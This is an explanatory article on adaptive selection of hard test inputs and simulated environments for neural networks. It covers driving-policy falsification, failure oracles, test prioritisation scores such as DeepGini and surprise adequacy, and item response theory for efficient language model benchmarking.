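# Adaptive selection of hard test inputs and environments for neural networks

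## Adaptive testing and the two assumptions it takes from software testing

Adaptive testing uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one. Engineers used it on ordinary software and industrial control systems before researchers applied it to neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. The aim is to concentrate a limited number of runs on the inputs where the network does badly. Developers also use a network's recent results to choose its next training tasks, and the term adaptive selection covers both uses. Adaptive testing inherited from software testing the assumptions that the same input gives the same result and that tests which exercise every part of a system will expose its faults.

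The system under test may be a single network, such as an image classifier, or a larger system that contains one. Much of the research deals with policies, which are networks that choose actions step by step in an environment. An environment is one concrete setting of a simulator, such as one traffic scene, and a rollout is one complete run of a policy. For example, suppose a policy drives a simulated car towards a crossing at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), starting 56 metres away. The tester can set the fog density, from 0 to 1, and the moment at which a pedestrian steps into the lane. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) describes two similar industrial examples. One is an emergency braking system, which an earlier study tested by varying the pedestrian's position and speed, the weather and the fog density, among other things.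 The other is a parking system, for which the tester varied the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, and the pedestrian's waiting time.

### Why random tests miss rare failures

Rare failures are easy to miss if we draw a set of scenes in advance from the deployment distribution (the inputs the system will meet in use, with their frequencies), run the policy on all of them and count the collisions. If the policy fails in one scene out of 10,000, a set of 1,000 random scenes has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of containing no failure. Larger sets take longer to run. In the emergency braking study, a simulation took 1.2 minutes on average, so 1,000 runs take 20 hours. Nejati and colleagues mention a satellite model that needs about 84 minutes per run.

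Road testing ran into the same difficulty early. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) judged that the four million test miles the self-driving company Waymo had driven by then were only enough to establish how often the most common hazards occur. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) traced the problem to the combination of rare dangerous events and the very large number of variables that describe a driving situation. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* warns that random testing may use nearly all of the test budget on safe cases that teach the tester nothing.

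Even among safe cases, a car that stopped 60 centimetres short of the pedestrian came much closer to failing than one that stopped 24 metres short. A tester who has fixed the whole test set in advance cannot use that difference to choose later tests.

### The adaptive loop

An adaptive tester acts on it by repeating five steps:

1. Define the space of valid inputs, for example fog density from 0 to 0.9 and a step-out time from 0 to 3 seconds.
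2. Run the system on one input from that space.
3. Let an oracle, which is whatever decides whether an output counts as a failure, judge the run.
4. Record a hardness score, a number that says how close the run came to failing.
5. Use the scores so far to pick the next input, and return to step 2.

The oracle determines whether a run failed, and the tester uses the hardness score to choose what to try next. In driving, a common score is the miss distance, the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian, with smaller gaps counting as harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car stops 12 metres short of the pedestrian at fog 0.1 and a step-out time of 2.0 seconds, 24 metres short at fog 0.4 and 1.0 seconds, and only 2 metres short at fog 0.7 and 2.4 seconds. The tester then tries a neighbour of the third scene, fog 0.75 and 2.5 seconds, and the gap shrinks to 60 centimetres. The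 next neighbour, fog 0.85 and 2.6 seconds, produces a collision on the fifth run.

Methods differ mainly in how they carry out the last step. *SimFusion* (2026), a tool for testing automated driving, uses an evolutionary search. It picks high-scoring scenes as parents, mixes the settings of two parents (such as the car's speed and the distance to the pedestrian), randomly perturbs the result and runs the new scene. It archives every scene it runs and, when the budget runs out, returns all those the oracle marked as failures.

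A tester that always moves towards the highest score may find a hundred versions of one collision and miss other failures. *FATE-VLA* (2026), which tests networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, therefore scores each candidate scene on both its predicted chance of failure and its difference from earlier scenes. A small model trained on the runs so far estimates the probability of failure, p_fail, and the program measures the scene's distance from those already tried. The score is α · p_fail + (1 − α) · distance, where α is a weight between 0 and 1 that changes during testing. If α is 0.5, a candidate with a failure probability of 0.9 and a distance of 0.1 scores 0.5, and it loses to a candidate with values of 0.4 and 0.8, which scores 0.6.

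Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) use a different safeguard in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*. They too train a predictor of failure. With probability ε, they test a situation drawn at random from natural conditions, regardless of its predicted chance of failure. Otherwise, they keep drawing until the predicted chance of failure passes a threshold. They retrain the predictor on the new results after every 5,000 tests. In a simulated chase, where three predators had to catch a prey before time ran out, they measured how well the predictor ranked failing situations above safe ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score began at 0.081. After 150,000 tests, it was 0.127 with no random draws, 0.156 with one draw in five random, and 0.149 with half of them random. These differences are modest, but some random draws are worth keeping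 regardless, because they give every kind of failure that occurs in natural conditions some chance of being found, even in situations the predictor rates as safe.

### Failure at one input and failure in use

To learn about the policy from a single collision at fog density 0.85 and step-out time 2.6 seconds, we have to separate what the tester chose from what the tester left to chance. We can write a run as f(x, ω), where x is the chosen pair of fog density and step-out time, and ω is everything else that varies between runs: noise in the simulated sensors, the order in which the computer schedules its processes, and any random choices inside the policy. For a language model, x is the prompt and ω includes the random draws used to sample the answer.

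The failure probability at x is then F(x) = P_ω[the oracle judges f(x, ω) a failure], the share of runs that would fail if the tester repeated x endlessly. The success rate at x, which matters in training, is p = 1 − F(x). The failure rate in use is R = E[F(x)] with x drawn from the deployment distribution D, so each input counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Yang and colleagues define F(x) as the probability of failure given a starting state, and keep it separate from the natural distribution of states. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) works with R, as the probability under standard traffic conditions that a safety measure falls below a threshold.

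The two can differ greatly. If the policy hits the pedestrian in six runs out of ten in dense fog with a late step-out, F(x) is 0.6 there. If such scenes make up one in 10,000 of those the car meets, they add only 0.00006 to R. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how much the measured accuracy of a single classifier can depend on D. The classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs, 86% with the proportions reversed, and 90.7% at the actual ratio in Germany, about four cats to three dogs.

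### Four goals

A tester can run the adaptive loop for four purposes, which need different methods. A standard survey, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), describes three of them and gives a formula for each. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues) also treats finding failures and estimating their probability as separate tasks.

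Falsification means finding any x on which the system fails. The tester can stop at the first collision and doesn't need to know D, so they can search in almost any order. However, the failure they find may be a rare one, such as a collision in fog that the region sees once in ten years. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. In its summary of the survey, the Stanford AI Lab listed as an unsolved problem how confident one can be that a system is safe when no failure has been found.

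Finding the most likely failure means maximising D(x) among the inputs that fail. For the driving policy, the answer might be moderate fog on an ordinary autumn morning with a pedestrian who steps out rather late, which an engineer would want to fix before rarer failures. This search needs a model of how common each situation is. Corso and colleagues start with the quantity that the search minimises, such as the miss distance, and subtract the likelihood of the situation multiplied by a constant λ that the tester picks. With a small λ the search looks for failures of any kind, and a larger λ makes it favour common situations.

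Estimating the failure rate R is measurement, and one collision gives little information about it. For plain random testing, Wiesbrock gives the approximate number of runs as n ≥ (z/d)² · r, where r is the estimated failure rate, d is the margin of error and z is a constant, 1.96 for 95% confidence. If r is one in 10,000 and d is half of r, n is about 154,000. At 1.2 minutes a run, that is 128 days of simulation on one machine. A tester who draws hard scenes more often can use far fewer runs, but has to know how much more often each scene came up than it would in use, and correct the estimate for the difference.

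The remaining goal is to improve the model. The Stanford AI Lab describes the simplest approach, in which engineers study the failures and fix the design in the next version. A trainer can also feed hard environments directly back into training. Because the system changes between runs, earlier test results become less reliable. *DreamTest* (2026), a method for testing agents trained by trial and error, identifies two ways this distorted earlier evaluations. Testers relied on failures recorded during training, which came from earlier versions of the agent, and they started their searches from known failures, which the search could then find again. *DreamTest* reruns each configuration on the final agent and counts only new failures.

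### Deciding what counts as a failure

All four goals depend on the oracle, and a good one is often hard to find for learned systems, a difficulty software engineers call the oracle problem. Even for collisions, engineers must define what counts as a failure. In both studies that Nejati and colleagues compare, a failure meant hitting the pedestrian at high speed, with thresholds that the engineers derived from each system's requirements. The search in the emergency braking study also favoured scenes in which the system had detected the pedestrian with high certainty, since a missed detection would have been the fault of the vision component, not the brakes. In other cases, no threshold can define failure. The 2018 work on rare-event simulation includes the example of a car that runs a red light, harming nobody, to escape an out-of-control truck coming from behind, where the question is whether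 the car drove correctly.

If a picture is labelled as a five and the network classifies it as a three, the network is wrong. But labels are expensive, and a search that generates new inputs has none for them. Test generators therefore usually alter a labelled picture slightly and assume that the label still holds. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, checked that assumption with 220 human assessors, five generators and three image tasks. It often failed on photographs of house numbers. Among the altered pictures that the assessors accepted as house numbers, on average only 38% still showed the original digit, and for two of the generators the share was 9%. In the other cases, the oracle had counted an error because the network's answer differed from a label that was no longer correct.

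A verifier checks the output against a rule, so it needs no labels. Corso and colleagues give an example from aviation: two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. A program can check any recorded flight against this rule and measure how far the aircraft stayed from the limit, and that margin also serves as a hardness score. A verifier is only as good as its rule, and nobody has written a rule that determines whether an image shows a cat.

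If neither labels nor rules are available, testers can use differential testing, which compares several systems that do the same job and treats disagreement as a sign of error. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) notes that this requires more than one implementation of the same function. The technique also misses mistakes that the systems share, and systems trained on similar data may well share some.

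Metamorphic testing needs only one system. The tester writes down a relation that must hold between the outputs for related inputs, without knowing any output in advance. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) gives the example sin(x) = sin(π − x), which any program for computing sines must satisfy. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes a driving test that repaints camera images with rain or snow and assumes that the network's output should stay the same. The fog example shows that such relations need care, because a good driver does slow down in fog. A safer relation would be that thinning the fog, with everything else equal, must not turn a safe stop into a collision. Metamorphic relations detect inconsistency, so a network that is wrong in the same way on both inputs passes. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided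 Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) counts a failure whenever a changed input changes the network's prediction, and classes such failures as violations of stability, not of correctness.

### Keeping the search to valid inputs

Ordinary programs often reject meaningless input. For example, a square-root function that expects a positive number raises an error when it receives a negative one. Riccio and Tonella point out that a neural network has no such check and accepts any array of numbers of the right shape, so an animal classifier given a picture of a car returns the name of an animal. They call an input valid if a human expert can confidently assign it a label from the task's domain.

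An unconstrained search drifts out of that domain because the hardness score is often highest where the task no longer makes sense. If the fog is dense enough, for example, the camera image is uniformly grey. Step-out times can cause the same problem. A car travelling at 14 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 12.25 metres to stop, so no driver could stop in time for a pedestrian who steps out after 3.5 seconds, when the car is 7 metres away. That scene is physically possible, but it produces a violent collision every time, and we learn nothing about the policy from it. A search that rewards impact speed will still fill its archive with similar scenes.

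Testers have several defences. They can restrict the ranges of the settings, which is why the step-out time above ended at 3 seconds. They can also add a penalty to the score. Corso and colleagues cite work that penalises simulated road users for breaking traffic law. In the parking study, the testers measured distance from the front of the car so that the search would favour collisions in which the front hit the pedestrian. In training, some methods score an environment by regret, the difference between the best achievable result and the policy's own. Regret is zero in an environment where no policy could succeed.

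Automatic validity checks only partly solve the problem of invalid inputs. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, 2021) found that three test generators without such a check produced many invalid inputs, which inflated the test suites' coverage figures. Riccio and Tonella tried two automatic validators, which measure how closely an input resembles the training data. The validators passed 84% of the generated pictures and agreed with human judgement in 78% of cases. They rejected nearly all the pictures from one generator, which redrew house numbers as black-and-white outlines, although people accepted 61%. On a set of everyday photographs, they accepted every picture from another generator, but people found meaningful content in only 60%.

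### Determinism and coverage in an ordinary program

The loop as described takes one verdict for each input, which is sound if a second run would give the same verdict. The determinism assumption is that, for a given x, the oracle's verdict on f(x, ω) is the same for every ω, so F(x) is either 0 or 1 and one run determines which. The coverage assumption concerns inputs that the tester has not run. It divides inputs into classes by the part of the system they exercise. Inputs in the same class are assumed to behave alike, so one test can stand for all of them, and a class without a test may hide a fault.

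Both come from programs like this one, which decides how hard to brake:

```
def brake(distance, speed):
    stopping = speed ** 2 / 16
    if distance <= stopping:
        return "full"
    elif distance <= 2 * stopping:
        return "light"
    else:
        return "none"
```

The function's result depends only on its two arguments. At 14 metres per second and a distance of 10 metres, it returns "full" every time, on any computer, so a programmer learns nothing by repeating the test. If the result changes after an edit, the edit is the cause. Larger programs contain some tests that pass on one run and fail on another without any change to the code. Engineers call these flaky tests and usually treat them as defects to remove.

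Coverage also applies naturally here. Code coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that at least one test has executed. Tests at 10, 20 and 40 metres execute all three branches, one each. Suppose the programmer had typed "none" by mistake in the middle branch. Every distance between 12.25 and 24.5 metres would then give the wrong answer. A single test would expose the fault, but only if it fell in that range. The programmer could then correct the output for the whole class of inputs by changing one word.

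The half of the assumption about untested parts is almost a matter of logic, since a line that never runs cannot produce a wrong result. The other half, that inputs in one class behave alike, is a rule of thumb, even for eight lines of code. If the programmer had written 15 instead of 16, all three tests would still pass, but at 13 metres the function would return "full" instead of "light". Testers respond by dividing the inputs more finely and adding cases near the boundaries. Wiesbrock states the principle behind this, the uniformity hypothesis of partition testing, which is that testers should keep subdividing until any two tests from the same class are equally suited to detecting a given error.

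For the driving policy, determinism would mean that the collision at fog 0.85 and 2.6 seconds happens on every run of that scene. Corso and colleagues note that most search methods that build a failure step by step, reusing stretches of earlier runs, need determinism so that they can replay those stretches exactly, though some others can allow for chance. A tester can shift part of ω into x by controlling the simulator's random seed, the number that fixes its random events. The Stanford AI Lab describes a test of an aircraft collision avoidance system in which the tester controlled the simulation only through the seed.

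To apply coverage to a learned policy, the tester has to decide what the parts are, because the policy has no branches that a programmer wrote to handle fog. The parts can be the network's neurons, in which case neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test drives above a threshold. They can also be cells of the input space, such as "fog between 0.8 and 0.9, step-out between 2.5 and 2.75 seconds". Wiesbrock uses cells and loosens the hypothesis to suit a learned system. The tester should subdivide the space until the failure rate is likely to be equal across samples from the same cell. Two runs from one cell may then end differently, but the cell has a single value of F.

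## Ranking existing test inputs by expected difficulty

Testers often have far more inputs than they can label. Suppose a fleet of cars has recorded 100,000 pictures of roadside objects, and the developers of a classifier can pay people to label 1,000 of them. If the classifier is wrong on 2% of the pictures, a random 1,000 will contain about 20 of the 2,000 errors. A good ranking would put many more of them in the first 1,000. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates how much work labeling takes with the image collection ImageNet, which more than 49,000 workers took about nine years to label. Running a trained classifier takes little effort by comparison, so testers usually run it on every picture and use the results to decide which ones people should label first.

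### Scores from the network's output

A classifier usually ends with a softmax function, which turns the network's raw outputs into one number per class. These numbers, p₁, p₂ and so on, lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest number. Feng and colleagues reasoned that a network is more likely to be wrong when it gives several classes similar numbers. Their score, DeepGini, is 1 − Σ pᵢ², which is the chance that two classes drawn at random from the softmax distribution differ.

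Three other scores use the same numbers. Suppose the classifier has three classes (pedestrian, cyclist and road sign) and produces these outputs for pictures A, B and C:

| Score | Formula | A: (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | B: (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | C: (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 1 − Σ pᵢ² | 0.62 | 0.185 | 0.039 |
| Maximum softmax | 1 − max pᵢ | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Margin | 1 − (largest p − second largest p) | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
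| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | 1.03 | 0.39 | 0.11 |

All four scores rank A first and C last. If C shows a pedestrian that the classifier mistook for a road sign, annotators will label the most dangerous of the three images last.

The scores can rank inputs differently when there are three or more classes. DeepGini rates an output of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) as more uncertain than (0.5, 0.5, 0), while the maximum softmax score and the margin reverse that order. With two classes, all four scores depend only on the larger probability and give the same ranking. Computing them takes negligible time, because each needs only a few operations per class once the network has run.

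Monte Carlo dropout, which takes more compute, runs the network many times on the same input with some neurons randomly switched off, and measures how much the predictions vary. *TopoMap* (2025) notes that this also works for networks that predict a quantity, such as a steering angle, and so have no softmax scores.

### Scores from the network's internal activations

A picture like C may still look unusual inside the network. Surprise adequacy is a family of scores that compare an input's activations, the numbers its neurons produce, with the activations recorded on the training data. Let a(x) be the list of activations for input x, usually taken from one or a few layers. There are three main versions:

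- **Likelihood-based (LSA):** −log f(a(x)), where f is an estimate of how densely the training activations lie around a(x). The estimate places a small bump at every training point and adds the bumps up.
- **Distance-based (DSA):** ‖a(x) − a₁‖ / ‖a₁ − a₂‖, where a₁ is the nearest training point of the predicted class and a₂ is the training point of any other class nearest to a₁.
- **Mahalanobis (MDSA):** √((a(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a(x) − μ)), where μ is the mean of the training activations and S is their covariance matrix. This is the distance from the mean, adjusted for how widely the activations vary in each direction.

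For example, if C lies 3 units from the nearest training picture of a road sign, and that picture lies 1.5 units from the nearest training picture of a pedestrian or cyclist, C's DSA is 2. A typical road sign 0.5 units from the same road sign picture would have a DSA of 0.33. A ranking by DSA would put C first, even though the network was 98% confident in its prediction.

*Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) explains that these scores take longer to compute than the softmax scores. The time to fit LSA's density estimate grows with the square or cube of the number of training examples, and LSA must then compare each new input with all of them. DSA also compares each input with the whole training set. MDSA needs only the mean and the covariance matrix, so its time per input does not grow with the training set, though the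 matrix grows with the square of the number of neurons. On a test set of handwritten digits, ranking took under 2 seconds with DeepGini, 60 seconds with MDSA, 152 seconds with LSA and nearly 18 minutes with DSA. (The MDSA and LSA figures are for versions that model each class separately.) Monte Carlo dropout, with 200 runs per input, took 221 seconds.

### Measuring how early a ranking finds failures

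The standard measure of a ranking is the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). Suppose a test set has N inputs, M of which the network gets wrong, and the ranking puts the wrong ones at positions T₁ to T_M. Then:

APFD = 1 − (T₁ + … + T_M) / (N · M) + 1 / (2N)

Suppose a model misclassifies two of ten pictures. If the errors are ranked first and second, the APFD is 1 − 3/20 + 1/20 = 90%. If they are ranked ninth and tenth, the APFD is 10%. If one is ranked first and the other, a confident error like C, is last, the APFD is 50%, which is also the average for a random order.

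If the network misclassifies M of N inputs, a perfect ranking has an APFD of 1 − M/(2N). The best possible score is therefore 99% when the network gets 2% of the inputs wrong, but only 75% when it gets half of them wrong, which makes scores from different test sets hard to compare. APFD also counts every misclassified input as a separate fault, so a hundred pictures of cyclists misclassified for the same reason count as a hundred faults, although an engineer might regard them as one.

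### The 2022 replication

Feng and colleagues reported that DeepGini found errors earlier than rankings based on coverage, which favour inputs that exercise more of the network. Weiss and Tonella repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 39 ranking methods and 32,200 networks trained across four tasks (handwritten digits, clothing, small colour photographs and film reviews). Each task had one clean test set and one with added corruptions such as noise, blur or typing errors.

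DeepGini's APFD ranged from 98.2% on clean digits to 68.9% on corrupted photographs, so it always did much better than a random order. It also beat the surprise scores on all eight sets. But the maximum softmax score, which takes one subtraction, came within 0.3 percentage points of DeepGini on every set, and Weiss and Tonella found no statistically significant difference among the softmax scores. On the film reviews, which have only two classes, all four softmax scores gave identical results, as their formulas imply.

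The replication also used ordinary corruptions instead of the adversarial examples used by Feng and colleagues, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately to make a network fail. Weiss and Tonella argued that adversarial examples favoured DeepGini, because many attacks stop changing the picture once a wrong class narrowly scores highest, which leaves the other classes with high softmax values. DeepGini had scored over 98% on digits with adversarial examples, but scored 87.8% with ordinary corruptions.

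The results were less clear for active learning, in which developers label selected inputs and add them to the training data. On corrupted clothing pictures, the original networks were 72.2% accurate. Retraining on randomly chosen pictures raised this to 75.2%, and choosing them with DeepGini added another 1.3 points, so most of the improvement came from adding new labels, however the pictures were chosen. On corrupted film reviews, DSA gained slightly more than DeepGini. One reason may be that finding errors and active learning need different inputs, since active learning benefits most from inputs that the training data represented poorly, some of which the network may already classify correctly.

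### Attempts to catch confident errors

Later methods try to find errors like C by looking at similar inputs. *Toward Efficient Testing of Graph Neural Networks via Test Input Prioritization* (2025) describes a method that averages an input's softmax values with those of its neighbours before applying a score such as DeepGini. If C's neighbours average (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the two sets of values are weighted equally, the result is (0.74, 0.205, 0.055). C's score then rises from 0.039 to 0.41, which puts it ahead of B if the model is as confident about B's neighbours as it is about B.

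Neighbour averaging helps only if the neighbours are informative. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 existing rankers on clean, corrupted and adversarial versions of four image and two text datasets. Neighbour averaging did better than DeepGini on adversarial clothing pictures (58.3% against 51.6%) but worse on clean ones (80.6% against 83.7%). Across all 18 test sets, the four plain softmax scores had average ranks between 5.8 and 6.7. Six newer methods designed to recognise failures in other ways had average ranks between 5.8 and 10.7, though three of them came first on one set each.

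The same researchers proposed a ranker that combines two measurements, ambiguity and atypicality, both based on nearby training examples. Ambiguity measures how probable the strongest rival class is compared with the predicted class. Atypicality is high when few training examples of the predicted class lie near the input. On most datasets, ambiguity had a weight of 0.8 and atypicality 0.2. This ranker came first on 14 of the 18 sets and second on the other four. Its lead over DeepGini was modest on clean photographs (78.8% against 77.2%) and large on adversarial house numbers (65.8% against 50.3%). It took between 11 seconds and 19 minutes per dataset, whereas the softmax scores took less than a tenth of a second once the network had run, and it also needs the training data and access to the network's internal features. These results come from the method's own developers, so independent replication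 would be useful.

DeepGini's near-random results on three of the adversarial image sets seem to contradict the argument that adversarial examples favour it. The type of attack may explain this, because an attack that stops as soon as the prediction changes leaves the network unsure, while one that continues can make it confident in the wrong answer. Li, Chen and colleagues used a mixture of five attacks on images. Their study also provides little evidence about surprise adequacy as a direct ranking, because they tested it only as surprise coverage, which groups the scores into intervals and favours inputs from intervals not yet represented. Weiss and Tonella had found that ranking by the raw scores often works better.

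There is no strong evidence so far for replacing the maximum softmax score as the first method to try on ordinary data. *MetaSel* (2025) describes mixed findings even among the simple scores, with DeepGini ahead in most comparisons and the margin ahead in some. With any score, testers should check the top of the list for invalid inputs, such as pictures too blurred for anyone to recognise. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTNAV*, point out that rankers of this kind do not explicitly weigh the loss of performance against how faithful an altered input is to the original.

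### Choosing questions for a language model

On many language model benchmarks, the answers are already known and most of the work is running the model. Softmax rankings don't reduce this work, because they require running the model on every question first. Their order also stays the same as people supply labels. Adaptive item selection, which researchers borrowed from educational testing, estimates each question's difficulty from other models' results, then uses the new model's answers so far to choose the next question.

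The method rests on item response theory, a statistical model of how people or machines answer test questions. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use a version with two parameters per question. The probability of a correct answer is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the question's discrimination, which determines how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. If θ = b, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

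The best question is the one whose answer tells us most about θ. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which is large when a small change in θ changes p a lot compared with the random variation in the answer. The slope of p is a · p(1 − p), and the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is p(1 − p). The information is the squared slope divided by the variance:

I = [a · p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = a² · p(1 − p)

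A question's information is a²p(1 − p), where a is its discrimination and p is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals a²/4. Suppose a model has ability 0 and three questions have discrimination 1 and difficulties of 0, 2 and 4. Its chances of success are 50%, 12% and 1.8%, and the questions carry 0.25, 0.105 and 0.018 units of information. We would need about 14 of the hardest questions to learn as much as from one at the model's level. A weak model and a moderately good one would both probably get the hardest question wrong, so a wrong answer hardly helps to tell them apart. Very easy questions are uninformative for the same reason. The quantity p(1 − p) is also used to select training tasks, where it is called learnability.

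Guessing shifts the best difficulty slightly. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, add a third parameter, c, for the chance that a weak model gets the question right anyway:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When c = 0.25, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, and a = 1, the most informative question is one the model answers correctly about 68% of the time.

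Their system, ATLAS, works as follows:

1. Start with an ability estimate of 0 and ask the question whose difficulty is closest to it.
2. Update the estimate after each answer.
3. Calculate the information of every remaining question at the new estimate, and pick one at random from the best five, so that the test does not rely too heavily on one type of question.
4. Stop when the standard error, 1/√(ΣI), falls below a chosen limit, after at least 30 and at most 500 questions.

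Hofmann and colleagues always take the single most informative question and stop after a fixed number.

### How much adaptive selection saves

Hofmann and colleagues estimated the difficulty and discrimination of the questions in six benchmarks from the results of 102 language models. They tested six other models at many points during training. To check whether the scores generalized, they used them to predict a model's rank on another benchmark of the same skill. With ten random questions and ordinary accuracy, the predictions were off by 20.0 places on average. Scoring random questions with item response theory reduced this to 14.1, and choosing the questions adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 questions, the error was 9.1 places for ordinary accuracy and 8.3 for item response theory with adaptive selection, so adaptive selection matters most when the budget is small. Adaptive selection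 also made scores fluctuate much less from one point in training to the next.

Unexpectedly, the method also avoided questions with wrong answer keys. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in the adaptive sets. Strong models don't reliably do better than weak ones on a mislabelled question, so its estimated discrimination tends to be low and the method rarely picks it. Ranking by softmax doesn't filter out mislabelled questions in this way.

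ATLAS used results from more than 3,000 models. On HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark with 5,600 questions, it estimated a model's ability from 41 questions with an average error of 0.157, on a scale that runs roughly from −3 to 3. Using 100 random questions gave an error of 0.240. The advantage was smaller when Li, Tang and colleagues converted the ability estimates into accuracy, with an error of 2.0 percentage points for ATLAS and 2.4 for the random questions. On a test of truthfulness, the random questions gave a slightly lower error than ATLAS (2.1 points against 2.3). ATLAS used fewer than half as many questions in both cases.

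The savings depend on past results still applying to new models. When Li, Tang and colleagues set the parameters of a science benchmark using only models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the average error in estimated ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 for a random split of models. The problem is more basic when a new model is much stronger than the earlier ones. Hofmann and colleagues note that questions none of the earlier models could answer all receive the same maximum difficulty, so the program cannot choose sensibly among them. If the new model can easily answer even the hardest questions, no selection rule can help. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) report in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* that two leading models scored 91.3% and 90.4% on the science benchmark GPQA but were more than 20 points apart on a harder version. Their own method composes new questions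 near a model's level when the existing ones are too easy.

### Finding failures or measuring ability

Ranking inputs by expected failure suits developers who want to find and fix errors. The most useful inputs for this have p close to 0, since a failure that happens every time is easier to diagnose than one that happens half the time. Adaptive item selection, which looks for inputs with p near 0.5, suits comparing models or tracking one model's progress. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same selection rule to safety tests. This can place a model on a safety scale with few questions, but developers who want to know which harmful requests the model will still carry out need to search for failures.

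Neither kind of test gives a failure rate directly. In an adaptive test without guessing, a weak model and a strong one may both get about half the questions right, because the strong one receives harder questions, so the result to report is the estimated ability, θ. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi et al., 2026) looked for questions that AI meeting assistants answer badly, and found failures in 7.1% of its adaptive tests against 2.9% with random probing. The higher figure shows that the search worked, but doesn't mean users would see failures in 7.1% of answers.

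The developers who can label 1,000 pictures may want to find errors and also know how common they are. They could label the 500 top-ranked pictures and another 500 drawn at random from the full set. If the true error rate is 2%, the random half would measure it to within about 1.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, and the ranked half would supply most of the errors to study.

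## Searching for inputs and simulated environments that cause failure

A ranking can only find failures among inputs that someone has already collected. To find a collision that no car has recorded, testers have to construct new scenes. Falsification treats this search as an optimisation problem. The tester defines a function c(x), such as the miss distance, that decreases as a run comes closer to failure, and looks for an input x that brings c(x) down to a threshold, which is zero for a collision.

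Rules with several conditions need a more careful cost. Engineers often use robustness, which is positive if a run obeys a rule and negative if it breaks it, and whose size shows the margin. For the aircraft separation rule (at least 500 feet horizontally or 100 feet vertically), let h and v be the horizontal and vertical distances at time t. The robustness of a flight is then:

ρ = min over t of max(h − 500, v − 100)

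Suppose two aircraft stay 2,000 feet apart horizontally. The robustness is 1,500 whether they are 900 or 150 feet apart vertically, so it doesn't reflect the progress a search makes by bringing them to nearly the same altitude. Corso and colleagues note that variables with large values can dominate robustness in this way. Dividing each margin by its limit helps here, because robustness then falls from 8 to 3 as the vertical distance shrinks.

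The input x can also be much larger than a pair of settings. In many tests, it is a sequence of disturbances, such as one gust of wind for each second of a flight. With ten possible gusts each second, a 50-second flight has 10⁵⁰ possible sequences.

### Choosing a search method

If the tester has the network's weights, gradient ascent is usually the fastest search method. It repeats the step x ← x + η∇L(x), where x is the input, L is the network's error on the correct answer and η is a small step size. The gradient ∇L gives the best direction for every pixel, so even a large image needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network per step. DeepXplore, an early tool for testing neural networks, used gradients to find inputs on which several networks disagree. For a driving policy, the gradient would have to pass through the simulator as well, and most simulators don't provide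 gradients. The method also stalls where the error barely changes, for example when a classifier is almost certain of its answer.

Evolutionary search, which mixes and mutates the highest-scoring scenes, needs only a score for each complete run. It can handle very large input spaces and different kinds of settings, such as speeds and numbers of lanes. However, it isn't guaranteed to converge, and it needs many runs. In one of the driving tests in *SimFusion*, a six-hour search in a detailed simulator completed only 70 runs on average, or seven generations of ten scenes.

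Bayesian optimisation is better suited to runs that take a lot of time or computing. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, then predicts the result for each untried scene and the uncertainty of that prediction. For example, the model might predict a gap of 3 ± 0.5 metres in one scene and 6 ± 4 metres in another. A common rule subtracts twice the uncertainty, which gives 2 and −2 metres, so the tester runs the second scene because its value is lower. The method can also allow for chance variation between runs. It usually uses Gaussian processes, which work poorly with many settings or runs.

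The cross-entropy method searches for a distribution of hard scenes. For example, the tester draws 1,000 scenes with an average fog density of 0.4 and keeps the 100 with the smallest gaps. If those 100 have an average fog density of 0.65, the tester draws the next batch around 0.65 and repeats the process. The method needs a graded score. If the oracle reports only failure or success, and nothing in the batch fails, the tester can't tell which 100 scenes to keep.

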